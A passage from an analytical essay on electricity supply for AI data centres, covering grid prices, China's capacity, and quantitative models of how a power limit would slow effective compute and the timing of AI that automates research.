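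Batteries help with the sudden swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. They can also power a site during a short peak in grid demand. But, as Ostrovsky notes, current systems run down after a few hours, so they can't replace a power plant for days.

*Offgrid AI*, a white paper, and other advocates of off-grid solar power argue that private networks of panels and batteries would be quick to build. Horton accepts this for a 100-megawatt site but not for a one-gigawatt site, which would need the same made-to-order high-voltage transformers as the grid. The size of such a site supports the objection. At Epoch AI's earlier ratio of 200 gigawatts of panels to 40 gigawatts of data centres, a one-gigawatt campus needs about 5 gigawatts of panels. At roughly two hectares per megawatt, they would cover 100 square kilometres. Moving that much power over such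 distances without large losses requires high voltage.

Some companies want to build data centres in space or at sea. Google is exploring solar-powered ones in orbit, Elon Musk is promoting the same idea, and Panthalassa has raised $250 million for floating ones powered by waves. In a suitable orbit the sun shines almost all the time, which removes the need for large batteries. But sunlight there carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so at 25% efficiency a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels, plus a square kilometre or more of panels to radiate its heat. A company would have to launch all of this along with the chips, and technicians couldn't easily replace a chip that failed. Data centres in orbit wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection, but they are unlikely to add many gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

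### Electricity prices and local air

Data centres can raise or lower electricity prices, because much of a bill pays for fixed equipment such as power lines. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so the grid costs customers 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that buys another 2 terawatt-hours without needing new equipment lowers this to 8.3 cents. If the utility must instead spend $400 million more a year to serve the data centre, and spreads that cost over all customers, the charge rises to 11.7 cents.

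Measurements show both effects. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found US states with faster-growing electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often rose less than the national average.

In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. Some analysts instead blame the grid operator's faulty demand forecasts, pointing out that Texas also has many new data centres but had a much smaller increase. In the region run by PJM, suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to reserve generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress reports that the bill would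 have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects waiting in PJM's queue had been connected to the grid.

Larger effects on household bills are still projections. University researchers cited by Korolov expect data centres to raise average US electricity costs by 6–29% by 2030, and by as much as 57% in some states.

Most of the measured harm to local air comes from Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide spiked after xAI installed its turbines. Ostrovsky notes that many other data centres are far from densely populated areas or use the existing grid, so Memphis is not typical. But similar harm could occur elsewhere if developers put unfiltered turbines beside more neighbourhoods.

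### Horton's case for investing now

Kirsten Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government for eight years, argues that the serious power shortage is still to come. She cites a projection that US AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. At that growth rate, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035. Large transformers and turbines take five years or more to arrive, so companies that want this power in the early 2030s have to order equipment and pay for new factories now. Otherwise, American AI scaling will slow even if nobody has decided to slow it.

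Manufacturers have a good reason not to expand on their own. Energy companies added more than 200 gigawatts of US power plants between 2000 and 2005, but the expected demand disappeared. In 2005 ABB closed transformer facilities and cut a tenth of the staff in that business, which its chief executive blamed on overcapacity. Horton notes that investment in factories has resumed, including a $528 million transformer plant that Hitachi Energy plans in Mississippi, but she thinks suppliers are still wary of another collapse.

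Horton's starting figure of 5 gigawatts is out of date. US capacity was already between 15 and 23 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow only 17–27% a year to reach 50 by 2030, compared with 58% in her projection. But if it did keep growing at 58%, the country would need 500 gigawatts by 2032 or 2033, sooner than she expects.

Horton also writes that 500 gigawatts of data centres would use more electricity than all American customers now buy. That is roughly true if they run at full power all year, using 4,380 terawatt-hours. At 70% of capacity they would use about 3,100 terawatt-hours, or around three quarters of the present total. Either amount would require expanding the grid far beyond anything now under construction.

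The slowdown she predicts has not appeared so far. The largest sites have kept growing, and total capacity has exceeded forecasts, partly because developers used spare grid capacity and portable turbines. But Horton reports that waits for portable turbines are lengthening too. Epoch AI's list of future sites also gives her view some support. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028, whereas doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size would give about 4,200 by then. The list includes only projects already under construction, so a faster builder could still reach that size. SpaceX's Arizona campus would do so if it won approval and opened on a schedule like Colossus 2's.

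Horton is probably right that hundreds of gigawatts won't be available in the 2030s unless somebody commits money years ahead. Her claim that the commitment must come now is less certain, because lead times could shorten as new factories open. AI companies could help those factories open sooner by paying deposits or signing long-term orders, so that they, rather than the manufacturers, bear the loss if demand collapses again.

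### China's supply

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* goes further than Horton, arguing that power already limits AI more than chips do, and that countries able to mobilise power and computing quickly are on track to overtake the United States. China is the obvious candidate, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds several times as much generating capacity each year. According to Kennedy, it also makes more transformers and other grid equipment than any other country.

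Yet China has much less AI capacity than the United States. Its data centres use about 74 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, compared with 256 for American ones, according to industry figures in E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 2025 dataset behind Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had 15%. Plentiful electricity hasn't made up for China's limited access to advanced chips, which the United States restricts through export controls.

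CSIS expects the controls to matter less over time, because a country with enough power can use larger numbers of weaker chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much power that takes. Epoch AI estimated in November that the site had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If it still had the 150 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI estimated for February, it used 16% as much power as Colossus 2 did at 946 megawatts, and so got less than half as much computing from each watt. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips would take about 2.1 gigawatts and fourteen times as many chips as Horinger has. China could probably find that much electricity more easily than it could make that many chips.

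## How much a limit on power would slow AI capability

If AI companies could get no additional power, AI would still improve, because chips and methods would keep getting better. How much progress would slow depends on how much computation each watt supports, how much more efficiently new methods can use that computation, and how much a model's abilities improve as a result.

The link between power and computation is well documented. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that over the same period the company's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips to 400,000 and then 1.7 million. Computing power per watt therefore rose by about a third each year, slightly less than the 40% annual gain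 in leading chips. The two rates are close partly because Epoch AI calculated the computing power from the gigawatts and a likely mix of chips.

### Effective compute

Suppose a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. A developer who still uses the full amount gets a model that would previously have taken twice as much. Researchers describe this as a doubling of effective compute:

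effective compute = physical computation × gain from better methods

They call growth in the second factor algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data.

Most estimates compare past models to see how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* studied 231 models and found a gain of nearly threefold a year, the rate mentioned earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on a single scale and found a gain of about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks whichever model reached each score with the least computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews several estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true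 rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The estimates vary widely partly because companies seldom disclose how much computation they used. Catch-up models can also learn from the outputs of a larger model, and the estimates leave out the computation used to train that larger model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. This method reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't produce a better model than the best one available, so the highest estimates are a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

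*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Ten times the training computation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares the time horizons of models of different sizes within two families, each trained with the same methods. Time horizon is a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Ten times the computation lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold, and this held fairly steadily over a 10,000-fold range of computation. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models,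 and two families are limited evidence.

### If power stopped growing

Suppose that each year a company's power doubles, its chips become 1.4 times as efficient, and its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows 8.4-fold a year (2 × 1.4 × 3). If its power stops growing, its effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year (1.4 × 3).

Ability tends to improve by a similar step each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor, so a logarithmic scale gives a fairer comparison of growth rates. On that scale, 4.2-fold growth a year is 67% of the pace of 8.4-fold growth, rather than half. A thousandfold increase would take 4.8 years instead of 3.2. The company would keep 60% of its earlier pace if methods improved only twofold a year, and 79% if they improved tenfold.

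The 1.4-fold gain requires new chips, however. A company whose power doubles every year has mostly new chips. Once its power stops growing, it can install a new chip only by switching off an old one. If it retires chips after five years, it would have few to replace at first, because it was much smaller five years earlier. Its computation would grow only about 1.5-fold in the first three years, compared with 2.7-fold if it replaced every chip annually. Over those three years, effective compute would grow at 58% of the earlier pace. Growth would then speed up as the largest batches of chips reached retirement.

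When power is scarce, the company could retire chips sooner, because replacing a three-year-old chip would provide 2.7 times as much computation from the same power. But hardware would cost about five times as much if the company replaced every chip every year instead of every five years.

### Whether better methods need more computation

The 67% figure also assumes that methods would improve just as fast if computation grew more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier estimate put the gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models to see how much each mattered, and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

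They then trained models of several sizes with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance and 1/29 to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that an early Transformer would have a 352-fold advantage at the scale of training in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and that gain also grows with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

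Much of the measured algorithmic progress may therefore have come from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale. If 88% of algorithmic progress depended on growing computation, a limit on power would cut that progress from threefold to about 1.6-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow at 37% of its earlier pace.

That is probably too pessimistic. The Transformer was already several times more efficient at small scale, so part of the 88% didn't depend on growth. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating them across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better data or the training that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI notes in its review of software progress that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily.

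Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought accepts that some gains from better methods depend on scale, but thinks the effect is small from one year to the next. In Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a hypothetical company triples its training computation and measures a threefold gain from better methods. At the previous year's scale, the same methods would have given a 2.5-fold gain. With the 2.5-fold figure, a company with limited power would keep 59% of its earlier pace. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the argument.

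Researchers also need computation to test ideas, and some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that only computation for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so in their model this progress slows in proportion to computation.

| Scenario | Effective compute, growth per year | Share of earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Power keeps doubling | 8.4-fold | 100% |
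| Power stops growing, methods unaffected | 4.2-fold | 67% |
| Power stops growing, Davidson's example | 3.5-fold | 59% |
| Power stops growing, 88% of algorithmic progress depends on computation | 2.2-fold | 37% |
| Power stops growing, all of it does | 2.0-fold | 33% |

Each row assumes that the company gets the full 1.4-fold gain from new chips.

Mertens and colleagues' results point towards the lower rows. Computation accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. In their data, the training computation of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved only 7.5-fold. They conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if computation grows more slowly. But their data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models appeared, and developers might still find ways to improve models that rely less on computation.

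### Models of a slowdown

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving growth in computation also halves growth in time horizons. They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

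The researchers also varied their assumptions. When they counted human researchers as an input, halving the growth in computation cut growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. When they assumed that returns to computation diminish, as the levelling-off in their data suggests, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

However, their starting assumption that time horizons double every seven months is out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months, so a slowdown that began in 2028 would come too late to delay it.

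In Epoch AI's model, investment in computation might slow because larger projects take longer to complete. Renting a few chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about six months, and building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, the industry would also need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

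Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars before they see what a smaller sum achieves, so delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. That slowdown isn't visible yet. The projection started from spending growth of about 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on computing was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

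Losing power would slow AI progress more than failing to get more. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a forum post, models a company that suddenly has only a tenth of its computation for research and training. Its progress would be about six times slower (80% range 3.5 to 8) than if it had kept all its computation but added none. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps the models it has already trained and can still improve its methods.

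### Taking a larger share of existing computation

A limit on the world's power wouldn't immediately limit the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The rest of the computing power ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems for social media, scientific models and much else.

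Leading developers can outbid other users for computing. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing from xAI, including all of Colossus 1. If two companies with a combined 20% of the world's computation raised their share to 80%, each could have four times as much on average without any new power plants, the same gain as doubling their power every year for two years. In Epoch AI's illustration, they would reach roughly that share within five years if their computation quadrupled annually while the world's tripled.

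Companies can also move computation from serving customers to research, though this may not gain them much. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its computation to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Moving the entire 19% to research would raise research computation by only 30% and eliminate the revenue that pays for it.

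After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would add chips for years and companies can train new models with the computing power they already have.

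A power shortage would therefore affect other users first. They would pay more for computing or go without, while the best models kept improving. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI published its estimates in May.

### If AI replaces researchers first

The most severe power shortages are projected for the 2030s, and some forecasters expect the most important AI advances before then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their AI Futures Project forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

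Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They infer from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Simple extrapolations from this and other data gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Data centres already built or under construction will provide most of the power available in 2027. A limit on power in 2032 couldn't prevent an advance made in 2027, but it could still affect later progress, because AI systems doing research run on chips and need more chips for their experiments.

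How much a limit on power would slow AI would depend on whether AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate on a fixed amount of hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an explosion is possible, hardware limits won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of computation the best objection to the idea, but argues that the shortage would probably not stop the explosion until a late stage.

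Economic models leave the question open. In Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an explosion requires AI to keep taking over more research tasks and to do more work per unit of computation. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double what AI can contribute in both respects. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, but the model leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments.

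Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more doubtful that AI progress can already keep accelerating by itself. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though it has been rising.

There are also good reasons to doubt the 2027 date. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved repeatedly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his own date earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80%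 reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google found.

A limit on power matters more the later AI becomes able to replace the best researchers. Nobody knows how much more effective compute that will take, so the rows of the table show three possibilities. The table assumes that effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year from the end of 2026 and that power stops growing at the end of 2029.

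| Increase in effective compute needed | No limit on power | Limit from 2030, methods unaffected | Limit from 2030, methods slow with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 1,000-fold | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2033 | 2035 | 2040 |

If a fivefold or thousandfold increase is enough, the limit makes little or no difference. If AI needs a millionfold increase, the limit delays it by about two years if methods keep improving at the same rate, and by about seven if that improvement slows along with computation. The table doesn't account for AI speeding up progress by doing its own research, which would bring all the dates forward, or for the leading companies, which could take a larger share of computation from other users.

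AI companies could help narrow the gap between 2035 and 2040 by publishing how well their newest methods work at the previous year's scale, the comparison in Davidson's example. If most of the gain remained at that scale, that would be evidence that methods can keep improving without much more power.
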